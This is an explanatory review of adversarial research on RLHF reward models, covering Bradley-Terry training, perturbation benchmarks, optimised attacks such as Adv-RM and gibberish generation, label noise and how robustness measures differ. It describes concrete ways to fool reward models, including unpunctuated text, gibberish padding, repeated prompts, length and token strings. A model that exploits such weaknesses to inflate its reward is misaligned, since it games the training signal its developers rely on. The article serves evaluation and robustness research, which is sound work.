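# Do adversarial findings about reward models generalise across models and datasets?

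## What are reward models and adversarial findings about them?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict how much a person would like the response. Developers use reward models to train language models because people can't grade every answer that a training run produces. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The language model being trained is called the policy. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers and to filter training data.

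A reward model scores answers as a substitute for human judgement, and some of its scores are wrong. An adversarial finding is evidence of such errors, obtained by deliberately looking for them. It may show that a reward model gives a high score to a bad answer, or that its ranking of two answers flips after a wording change that should not matter. Most of these findings come from a few models and one or two datasets.

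### How comparisons become scores

Reward models are trained on a preference dataset, a set of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected one. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two, so the response they picked in that task is the worse one.

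To build the reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and give it a new final layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, explain. Write r(x, y) for the number that the model assigns to response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers the chosen response:

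P(chosen preferred) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. The training loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the dataset. Suppose a model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the probability is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70, so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the parameter updates.

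The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 produce the same loss as any other pair with the same difference, so a score has no meaning on its own and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. The formula also does not take into account why people preferred a response. If they happened to choose the longer response in most pairs, a model can lower its loss by rewarding length.

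The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. A model with margins of 1.5, 0.1, −0.3 and 2.0 on four pairs has a ranking accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so a margin of 0.1 counts as much as one of 2.0, even though a slight change in either response's score could turn the 0.1 margin negative.

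On familiar data, the margin between a reward model's scores for two responses indicates how likely its preference is to match the human label. When Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against margin, models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. However, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so some of a reward model's apparent errors are on pairs where people disagree.

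*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output only a number, as described above, from generative reward models, which are language models that give their assessment as text, often with a critique. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, while an outcome reward model scores only the final answer.

Five datasets come up repeatedly in research on robustness. Developers train reward models on the first three and use the last two as tests:

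- Anthropic HH-RLHF is the dataset of Bai and colleagues, with about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.
- PKU BeaverTails, which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, built at Peking University, has 361,903 pairs of answers to provocative questions, with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- HelpSteer, from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, has 37,120 samples in which annotators rated each response by itself, from 0 to 4, on five attributes; the later *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) added direct comparisons.
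- RewardBench, the benchmark of Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 pairs across chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.
- RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six domains and mostly sets one right response against three wrong ones, which lowers the random baseline to 25%; models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

### Perturbations and optimised attacks

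A perturbation is a fixed change to the text that a researcher makes without consulting the reward model under test. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench. In one example, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected one names three animals. A paraphrase changes the chosen response to "Shark and dolphin" and rewords the rest similarly. The chosen response is still better, so the ranking should not change. Across the benchmark, leading reward models lost accuracy under such changes and in many cases did worse than random guessing. In one case, changing the format of the final answers to mathematical problems cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

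An optimised attack uses a particular reward model's own scores to search for inputs that the model scores too highly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Strong disagreement between the two suggests that a response is poor and unlike anything in the training data. Against Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B reward model, Adv-RM produced harmless answers with no punctuation, which the model scored unexpectedly highly.

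A perturbation test measures the damage from a change chosen in advance, such as a typing error, while an optimised attack measures how much damage an extensive search can do to one model. Wu and colleagues expected learned, targeted attacks to do more damage than their own fixed changes.

### The four parts of a finding

Every adversarial finding comes from a particular reward model, dataset, attack and judge. The judge is the person, model or rule that decides which response is really better. An attack succeeds only when the reward model and the judge rank a pair of responses differently. In paraphrase studies, researchers rely on the original human label and assume that it still holds after the rewording.

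Bukharin and colleagues varied three of the four parts, so their results are a good illustration. They attacked three reward models with Adv-RM and with older methods such as TextFooler. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and here it kept the versions that raised the target's score most. They used human annotators and two large language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, as judges. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

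| Reward model | Attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | TextFooler | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | TextFooler | 18 | 38 | 2 |

Under the same attack, Llama-Nemotron 70B appears highly vulnerable when humans judge the responses and fairly robust when Llama 405B does. The gap is 59 points, which sampling noise does not explain, since the standard errors are about 5 points. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language model judges may misjudge the same responses as the reward models. The procedures also differed, because a language model's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped.

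Researchers can test whether a finding generalises by changing one of its four parts and checking whether the claim still holds. For example, they can test the claim "Adv-RM misleads Skywork-Gemma 27B on these prompts, according to human annotators" with another reward model, other prompts, another attack or another judge. The claim may hold in some of these tests and fail in others. If researchers change two parts at once and the result changes, they can't tell which part is responsible. Bukharin and colleagues kept the dataset fixed in this comparison, using a single held-out set of 128 prompts.

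### Three meanings of "transfer"

Researchers who say that an attack "transfers" between reward models may mean any of three things. Transfer of examples means inputs found against one reward model also mislead another. Transfer of the method means the same search procedure also succeeds when rerun on another reward model, perhaps with different inputs. Recurrence of a weakness means several reward models make the same kind of error, such as rewarding responses for being long.

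In the Adv-RM experiments, the attack method transferred across reward models, but the adversarial examples it produced mostly did not. The method had success rates between 79% and 100% on three reward models, according to human judges. Bukharin and colleagues found some weak transfer of examples involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. The models' weaknesses also differed. Skywork-Gemma 27B gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 340B to text without punctuation.

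In *JevAdvBench* (2026), which tests decision models rather than reward models, inputs found against one model flipped between 34% and 52% of the correct decisions of eight others without any further search. A search method can also work on one model and fail on others. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for short strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. On a small process reward model, Skywork-1.5B, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. On the 7-billion-parameter version it rose from 0.29 to 0.35 at best, and on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B the longest string lowered it from 0.66 to 0.44. Their explanation for the Qwen result is that the model scores a solution by its worst step, so raising the score of one step does not help if another step's score drops.

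Whether a weakness recurs depends on how broadly one describes it. Loss of accuracy under rewording recurs widely. Wu and colleagues found similar drops in scalar and generative reward models, both small and large. This is hard to reconcile with the view in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that generative reward models generalise more robustly to unfamiliar datasets, though a reworded prompt and an unfamiliar dataset are different challenges. Models differ more when the weakness is described more narrowly. The scalar model with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes Wu and colleagues tested. Tiwari and colleagues found a larger difference between models when they paired a solution with an unrelated question. Skywork-7B's score typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's score mostly stayed high.

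### Existence claims and general claims

One example is enough to prove that some inputs fool a reward model. Bai and colleagues published an example in which a user asks how the American presidential election works. Their reward models strongly favoured a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes over a better response that admitted to not knowing. This was the worst example in the evaluation set, so it doesn't show how often the models are fooled. Humans had also written it, whereas the reward models had learned only from machine-written responses.

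"Reward models are fragile" is a claim about many models and datasets, most of which nobody has tested. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, documents how easily researchers move from results on specific systems to general claims. A well-known 2017 study cut a leading reading-comprehension system's score from 81 to 39 by altering the passages. Later papers cited this result as a fact about current deep learning, although a 2019 system already scored 69 on the same altered test. Bowman also points out that any model that makes errors will score zero on a test set made up of those errors. A high success rate for an optimised attack therefore doesn't show how often a reward model goes wrong in ordinary use.

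Testing an attack on a few reward models gives only weak evidence that it works on reward models in general. If a share s of all reward models resists the attack, the chance that it succeeds on all n randomly drawn models is (1 − s)^n. At the 95% confidence level, s could therefore still be as high as 63% if the attack succeeds on three out of three models, and 26% if it succeeds on ten out of ten. Real samples provide weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because researchers tend to pick models from the top of a leaderboard, and models from the same developer may share training data and a base model. Similarly, thousands of pairs from one dataset can give a very precise estimate of a model's accuracy on that dataset, but they still count as only one dataset when judging whether a finding generalises across datasets.

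Claims that a training method makes a reward model robust face a stricter standard, because they imply that no attack of the relevant kind will succeed, and a single new attack can refute them. Bukharin and colleagues found that their attack, Adv-RM, no longer worked after two rounds of training the reward model on examples Adv-RM had generated. This is good evidence of robustness to Adv-RM, but it doesn't establish whether a different search would find successful attacks.

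## Why might a result on one dataset fail on another?

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) scored 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF with two 435-million-parameter reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. OpenAssistant trained the earlier model on WebGPT (long answers to open questions), a collection of summaries, and a set of synthetic instructions. It trained the later one on those datasets and HH-RLHF.

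The earlier model agreed with the human label on 57% of the HH-RLHF pairs, and the later model agreed on 74%. But the earlier model had correctly ranked 8% of all pairs that the later model got wrong.

To test robustness, Revel and colleagues had a small language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite both texts in each pair for a random 1% of the data (about 1,600 pairs). The instruction, given in an earlier edition, *SEAL* (2024), was to change only vocabulary and grammar and keep the meaning, intent and intensity of every sentence. The rewriting therefore perturbs the texts but is not an optimised attack.

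The later model agreed with the human label on 71% of the rewritten pairs, three percentage points lower than before. Revel and colleagues then used a regression to test whether changes in coherence, eloquence or positive tone predicted new errors. Only tone had a significant effect. When a chosen response became less positive, or a rejected response became more positive, the odds of a new error rose by just over 10%.

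This is good evidence that mild rewording lowers the later OpenAssistant model's accuracy on HH-RLHF. With about 1,600 pairs, the standard error is roughly 1.1 points, so the true drop is probably between 1 and 5 points. The result about tone is less certain because it depends on GPT-4 Turbo's labels for which responses sounded positive. When Revel and colleagues repeated the labelling with two smaller models, the labels for harmlessness and coherence largely matched, but those for sentiment and eloquence were sometimes uncorrelated.

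The experiment can't show how much accuracy another reward model would lose, or whether tone would matter on a dataset of programming problems. Only the later model went through the rewriting test, and the two models are closely related anyway.

*SEAL* gives figures for two other datasets, but they conflict with the source it cites. It reports that the earlier model's preference differed from the human label on 49% of WebGPT pairs and 66% of summary pairs, which would make the model worse than chance at judging summaries. The cited model card, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists accuracies of 61.1% and 72.2% for the same model, so its error rates should be about 39% and 28%. Revel and colleagues call the discrepancy small and attribute it to the way OpenAssistant split text into tokens, but the gap for summaries is 38 points, and the two sources differ on which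 dataset is harder for the model. The figures therefore can't be used as evidence of how the result varies between datasets.

### How preference datasets differ

A reward model's accuracy varies a lot between datasets, even without any perturbation. OpenAssistant reports that the later model correctly ranked 61.6% of held-out pairs from WebGPT, 69.3% from HH-RLHF, 71.5% from the summaries and 99.9% from the synthetic instructions. The effect of a perturbation can also vary between datasets, for several reasons.

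Datasets differ in the topics their prompts cover. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts of five open preference datasets by task. Requests for information make up 51% of HelpSteer and 37% of ORPO, a general-purpose mixture. Mathematics makes up 29% of ORPO, and Code-Preference-Pairs consists entirely of programming tasks. Many perturbations affect only some topics. Changing the format of final answers, which lowered accuracy on the mathematics in RewardBench, has no effect on a request for travel advice. The overall drop in accuracy is the average of the drops on each topic, weighted by the topic's share of the prompts. If a change lowers accuracy by 20 points on mathematics and 2 points on everything else, the overall drop is 7.2 points on a dataset with 29% mathematics and 2.9 points on one with 5%.

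Human feedback datasets also differ widely in where their responses come from. PRISM, for example, contains responses from 21 language models, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Bai and colleagues' models, trained only on machine-written responses, misjudged a human-written one. A reward model may also be reliable on one language model's style and less reliable on another's.

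Response length matters because many reward models favour longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained reward models on WebGPT, on technical questions from Stack Exchange with labels derived from upvotes, and on RLCD, a set of conversations with synthetic preferences. Scores correlated strongly with length. Training policies against these reward models raised scores on WebGPT and RLCD mainly by making outputs longer. Among outputs of similar length, scores improved only slightly.

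A reward model's preference for length can make the same perturbation harmless on one dataset and damaging on another. Suppose 50 words of padding are added to every rejected response. If the chosen responses are usually 200 words longer, they remain longer after the padding, and the model still ranks them first. If the two responses are usually about equally long, the padding makes the rejected one longer, and many rankings flip.

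Formatting can have a similar effect. For three collections of human feedback, *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures roughly how often one response in a pair uses more bold and italics than the other. The figure is 60% for general arena data, which come from users comparing chatbots. It is 31% for MultiPref, which combines expert and non-expert votes, and 2% for PRISM, which focuses on value-laden topics. A test that removes bold and italics would therefore alter many comparisons in the arena data and almost none in PRISM. A reward model that relies heavily on bold text could pass this test on PRISM without being robust to formatting.

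A stronger case is a formatting artefact, a superficial feature that reveals which response was chosen. OpenAssistant suspects the synthetic instructions contain such a pattern, because every model on its card ranks at least 99.7% of them correctly. If rewording removed the pattern, accuracy could fall sharply even if the models judged answers as well as before.

### How people produce the labels

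An annotation policy determines who compares the responses, what they are asked to judge and how their answers become a label. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) points out that developers of feedback datasets must also choose the topics and decide whether to serve individuals or reach a collective verdict. As a result, labels can mean different things from one dataset to another. HH-RLHF records crowdworkers' choices, UltraFeedback uses feedback from AI systems, and the labels for the Stack Exchange data reflect upvotes.

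*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the labels don't show whether annotators value politeness. A test that makes one response rude then creates a comparison that no annotator has judged.

Where responses do differ in politeness, annotators may disagree about its value. *Feedback Forensics* reports that annotators in MultiPref and PRISM tend to prefer politer responses, but those in the general arena data do not. The arena annotators also show little or no preference for less harmful responses. If a perturbation makes the chosen response less polite but keeps its content, some PRISM annotators might switch to the other response. A reward model that also switches could then be right, but a researcher who keeps the original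 label would count the switch as an error. The original label is more likely to remain valid on the arena data.

The same problem affects the result about tone in *SEAL*. Revel and colleagues treat positive tone as an unintended influence on the reward model, but their appendices show that the chosen responses in HH-RLHF were more positive on average than the rejected ones, with mean sentiment scores of 0.21 and 0.13. The annotators may have liked the tone, or the better answers may have happened to sound more positive. Either way, the reward model learned a pattern in the labels, and a model trained on other data may be less sensitive to tone.

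Revel and colleagues also show that training data can reverse what a reward model favours. With the other measured features held constant, the earlier model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, while the later model, after training on HH-RLHF, scored them 2.09 points higher. The models use different scales, so the sizes of these differences are not directly comparable, but their signs are. Testing only the earlier model would have suggested that this kind of reward model prefers harmful answers.

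### Label noise

Some labels are wrong, and others record a choice between responses that people can barely tell apart. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in open preference datasets may be corrupted. They tracked the loss on each pair during training. Most pairs soon had a low loss, but some kept a high loss, which suggests that their labels may contradict what people prefer. For a third group, the loss fluctuated and the model's predictions were close to random. Manual inspection showed that this group included pairs that people also found hard to judge.

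Label noise in the training data changes the reward model. Zhang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs in three datasets, trained 3-billion-parameter models on the data, and measured their accuracy on RewardBench. The table shows accuracy with ordinary training, in per cent.

| Training dataset | No swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
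| HH-RLHF | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

Swapping 40% of the labels reduced performance by about 2 points with HH-RLHF and 23 points with Skywork-Reward. A researcher who had used only HH-RLHF might have concluded that reward models tolerate label noise well. The results may differ because HH-RLHF already contained many errors. Zhang and colleagues estimate its original noise at about 20% to 30%, and describe Skywork-Reward as carefully curated.

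Errors in the test labels have a different effect. They change the measured accuracy and leave the reward model as it was. Let a be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, and suppose that a random share η of the test labels is wrong. The model then appears to be right when it agrees with a correct label and also when it makes the same mistake as a wrong label:

measured accuracy = (1 − η)a + η(1 − a) = η + (1 − 2η)a

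If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the measured drop in accuracy is the true drop multiplied by 1 − 2η. With 25% of labels wrong, a true drop of 6 points appears as 3 points. If 20% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, as estimated, the 3-point drop in *SEAL* would correspond to a true drop of 5 to 7.5 points. The same model would show a larger drop on a dataset with fewer wrong labels, even if the rewording reduced its true accuracy by the same amount.

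This correction assumes that the wrong labels are random, but evidence in *SEAL* suggests they are not. Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether each response was helpful and whether it was harmless, and derived a preference from the answers. It had no preference on 73% of the pairs. Where it had one, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with that label, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. Either many of the human labels on the latter pairs are mistaken, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models share some errors. If the labels are mistaken, part of the 26% disagreement comes from the dataset rather than from a weakness in the later model.

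### Overlap between training and test data

A reward model usually does better on pairs it has already seen in training. The later OpenAssistant model agreed with 74% of the human labels in *SEAL*, which tested it on its own training data, and with 69.3% on held-out HH-RLHF pairs. The earlier model, which had not trained on HH-RLHF, scored 57% in *SEAL* and 55.6% on the held-out pairs. The two test sets may therefore differ slightly in difficulty, but about 3 points of the later model's 4.7-point gap probably come from having trained on the data.

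Overlap with the training data can make a reward model look more or less robust than it is. Training increases the margins on familiar pairs, so a perturbation has to change the scores more to flip a ranking. But if the model has partly memorised the original wording, rewriting the text removes that advantage. This could explain the whole 3-point drop in *SEAL*, because the later model was still more accurate on the rewritten pairs (71%) than on held-out text. Rewriting some of the held-out pairs would show whether accuracy falls as much on unfamiliar text.

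Datasets can also overlap. Djuhera and colleagues found that TuluDPO, a large general-purpose dataset, shares a substantial part of its content with UltraFeedback. If an attack succeeds on both, some of the apparent replication comes from testing the same pairs twice.

### A worked example with margins

Even without these problems, results can differ greatly between datasets because their margins differ in size. As a hypothetical example, suppose one reward model scores two datasets and a perturbation lowers every margin by exactly 1. The margins on both datasets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, but their mean is 3 on dataset A and 0.75 on dataset B.

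If margins are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, ranking accuracy is Φ(μ/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The perturbation changes this to Φ((μ − 1)/s).

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | Φ(2) = 97.7% | Φ(0.5) = 69.1% |
| Accuracy after | Φ(1.33) = 90.9% | Φ(−0.17) = 43.4% |
| Drop | about 7 points | about 26 points |

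The reward model and the perturbation are the same for both datasets, and every margin falls by 1. Accuracy drops by different amounts because only pairs with an original margin between 0 and 1 change from right to wrong, and these make up about 7% of dataset A and 26% of dataset B. A researcher who tested only dataset A might call the model fairly robust, while one who tested only dataset B would report that it does worse than random guessing after a small change.

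Real datasets differ in this way. Djuhera and colleagues scored their five datasets with a single reward model, FsfairX. The margins on TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback were spread widely, with many large positive values, whereas those on HelpSteer clustered around zero. On each of these four datasets, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. If the margins were normally distributed, their mean would be between 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations above zero, which is much closer to dataset B, at 0.5, than to dataset A, at 2.

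In the example, the perturbation always favours the rejected response. A perturbation that rewrites both responses, as in *SEAL*, may raise some margins and lower others. Suppose the changes average zero, have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of the original margins. Accuracy then becomes Φ(μ/√(s² + 1)), which is 2.5 points lower on dataset A and 3.0 points lower on dataset B. The drops are now small and almost equal because some rankings change from wrong to right, which offsets part of the damage. Many rankings can therefore flip even when accuracy falls only slightly.

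### Real differences and products of the measurement

Different results on two datasets reflect a real difference in vulnerability if people would judge that the reward model makes more mistakes on one kind of input, but they are a measurement artifact if only the labels, the mix of prompts or the model's familiarity with the data has changed.

Errors in the test labels and overlap with the training data are measurement problems that affect the reported drop without showing how the model will handle new prompts. Errors in the training labels, artefacts in the training data and the annotation policy behind it affect the model itself, because it learns from them. They explain why one trained model differs from another, but not why the same model performs differently on two test sets.

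Differences in topic, response source, length and formatting can change a result in two ways. A reward model may be more vulnerable on mathematics than on casual conversation, which should matter to a developer who uses it for mathematics. But even if its vulnerability on each topic is the same in both datasets, the overall drop in performance can differ because one dataset has a larger share of mathematics. Comparing the drops within each topic, or among pairs of similar length and format, separates the two explanations.

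What counts as a mistake depends on the test set's annotation policy. If one group of annotators values politeness and another does not, a reward model that penalises rudeness can be right for the first group and wrong for the second. The two results then measure agreement with different preferences, so they can differ without either being a measurement error.

Small margins are harder to classify. In the invented example, the perturbation changes the reward model's scores by 1 point everywhere, so its effect on scores is no stronger on dataset B. But a developer who uses the model to choose between responses like those in dataset B will get more wrong choices. A flipped ranking is a real failure if people clearly prefer one response, but it does little harm if they barely care which one they receive, as may be the case for many of the pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo had no preference.

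A training method that makes models robust on one dataset may also fail to do so on another, even when the developer retrains the model on the new dataset. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) made versions of a standard image dataset, CIFAR10, by pushing pixel values towards black or white while keeping the content recognisable. They trained new models on each version with adversarial training, which uses examples that an attack has altered, and then attacked every model with the same search for small pixel changes. As the images became more saturated, accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to 79.7%. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%, and models with ordinary training kept almost the same accuracy up to that level of saturation.

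Ding and colleagues give a mathematical example of how a result on one dataset can fail on another. Their images have d pixels, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε. The classifier makes no errors on unaltered images. If the correct label depends only on whether the first pixel is above one half, the attacker can flip the classifier's answer on a share 2ε of the images. If the label instead depends on whether the sum of all pixels is above d/2, many small changes add up, and the attacker succeeds on a share of at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). For images the size of those in CIFAR10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the shares are about 6% and at least 92%.

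Accuracy without an attack is a poor guide to which dataset will be harder to defend. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with a version showing only the outlines. After ordinary training, the outlines were harder to classify, with 88.3% accuracy compared with 92.7% for the full images. After adversarial training, however, accuracy under attack was 86.6% on the outlines and 65.3% on the full images.

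These figures don't predict how large the effect would be for reward models, because reward models read text, and an attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes to text. The cause is unclear even for images. Ding and colleagues suspected that robustness depended on the distance between images of different classes, but when they matched that distance across versions of a dataset of handwritten digits, the models still differed in robustness.

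## Are the results of different studies comparable?

Two studies tested the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, but used different measures. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to attack the reward model, which then scored gibberish above a good answer in 100% of cases. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, applied ten perturbations to chat data and reported effect sizes between −0.49 and 0.55. The 100% is the success rate of an optimised attack, while each effect size is an average loss of confidence divided by its spread, so neither figure can be converted into the other.

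### Five measures

Let A be a model's ranking accuracy before a perturbation and A′ its accuracy afterwards. Wu and colleagues report the absolute drop:

absolute drop = A − A′

They count only the pairs that a perturbation can apply to, so a change to Python code is scored only on the Python pairs. They also weight every pair equally, whereas RewardBench uses a more complex average, so even their accuracies on unperturbed pairs are not directly comparable with RewardBench's published scores.

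Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, report the relative drop in win rate, which is their name for ranking accuracy:

relative drop = (A − A′) / A

Their printed formula does this division separately for each pair, so it divides by zero whenever the model ranked the original pair wrongly. They may have divided the averages instead, as above, or left those pairs out. Suppose a model ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly, and a perturbation makes 12 of those rankings wrong but corrects 6 of the other 40. Dividing the averages gives a drop of 6/60, or 10%. Leaving out the pairs the model originally ranked wrongly gives 12/60, or 20%. *JevAdvBench* explicitly leaves out such pairs, because an attack can't spoil a decision that was already wrong.

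Zhang and Huo's team measure how often an attack beats a reference answer, written in their case by GPT-5:

attack success rate = share of attack responses with r(x, attack) > r(x, reference)

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, use pairs in which a flawed answer closely resembles a sound one, and report how often the reward model prefers the sound answer:

gold-preference rate = share of pairs with r(x, sound) > r(x, flawed)

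This measure is ranking accuracy on difficult pairs, with ties counted as failures. It has no "before" value, so it can't be converted into a drop in accuracy. The average also hides a lot of variation. GRM-Llama-3.2 averaged 74%, but it scored the sound answer higher in 100% of pairs in one category of faulty reasoning and in only 21% of pairs where the flawed answer lacked the necessary caveats.

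Zang and Wei's team use a paired effect size. For each pair, they convert the margin into a confidence c = σ(margin), the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response is better. With c′ as the confidence after the perturbation:

d = mean of (c − c′) / standard deviation of (c − c′)

A positive d means the model's confidence in the correct ranking fell. The advantage of d over accuracy is that it also reflects drops too small to flip a ranking. However, the same change in margin affects confidence differently depending on where it starts. A fall in margin from 5 to 4 lowers confidence from 0.993 to 0.982, while a fall from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers it from 0.62 to 0.38. Doubling all of a model's scores would not change any ranking, but it would change the confidences and possibly d.

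Dividing the average score change by its standard deviation can also make a small, consistent change look as serious as a large, irregular one. In Tiwari and colleagues' tests of a Skywork process reward model, shortening a solution's wording lowered the score by 0.04 on average (standard deviation 0.07), while inserting hallucinated content lowered it by 0.15 (standard deviation 0.30). The effect sizes are similar, about 0.6 and 0.5, although the average change was nearly four times larger for the hallucinations.

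### How the choice of measure changes the result

Suppose a perturbation lowers accuracy from 90% to 75% on an easy dataset and from 60% to 50% on a hard one, where guessing would be right half the time on both. Accuracy falls by more points on the easy dataset, but the model loses only 37.5% of its advantage over guessing there, compared with all of it on the hard dataset. It is therefore useful to calculate this share as well as the drop in accuracy. The share is (A − A′) / (A − c₀), where A and A′ are the accuracies before and after the perturbation and c₀ is the accuracy of guessing.

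| | Easy dataset | Hard dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy after | 75% | 50% |
| Absolute drop | 15 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Loss of accuracy above chance | 37.5% | 100% |

The absolute drop is larger on the easy dataset, the loss above chance is larger on the hard one, and the relative drop is the same on both. The absolute drop measures how many extra mistakes a developer can expect, which is 15 per 100 pairs on the easy dataset. The loss above chance shows how much useful information is left in the rankings, and on the hard dataset there is none. The relative drop is harder to interpret because it treats 0% as the baseline, even though a coin toss would score 50%.

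Random guessing is also more accurate on some benchmarks than on others. On most of RewardBench 2, guessing is right 25% of the time, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% would remove only 29% of the accuracy above chance.

The same thing happens with real data. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, tested it on four parts of RewardBench, and averaged the results over their perturbations. The last two columns are calculated from their figures, and small mismatches come from rounding.

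| Part of RewardBench | Before (%) | After (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop (%) | Loss above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 16 | 35 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 23 | 80 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 11 | 27 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 24 | 57 |

The absolute drop is largest on Reasoning, which covers code and mathematics, but the loss above chance is largest on Chat Hard.

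Relative drops in accuracy are especially easy to misread when the starting accuracy is low. Pathmanathan and Huang's original reward model correctly ranked 63.3% of their HH-RLHF test pairs and 68.8% of their BeaverTails pairs. Guessing would rank 50% correctly, so a relative drop of 21% on HH-RLHF or 27% on BeaverTails would leave the model no better than chance.

A smaller drop in accuracy doesn't always mean a better model. Wu and colleagues also trained a version that gives paraphrases similar scores. On Safety, the perturbations lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points, from 78.9% to 73.1%. The standard model lost 9.2 points, but it started higher and was still more accurate afterwards, at 75.3%.

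Different measures may also explain some apparent contradictions between studies. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are more robust on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, but Wu and colleagues' model lost the most accuracy on Reasoning. The two studies also used different models, benchmarks and perturbations, so we can't tell from the published figures which difference is responsible.

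### What counts as a successful attack

Success rates depend on the score an attack has to beat. The gibberish attack had to score higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues trained their attack, Adv-RM, to beat the average score of ordinary responses from the model it started from. Results also depend on the length limit. In one version of the gibberish attack, full responses of 2,048 tokens scored above 30 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. Cutting them to 1,792 tokens reduced the average to about 7.

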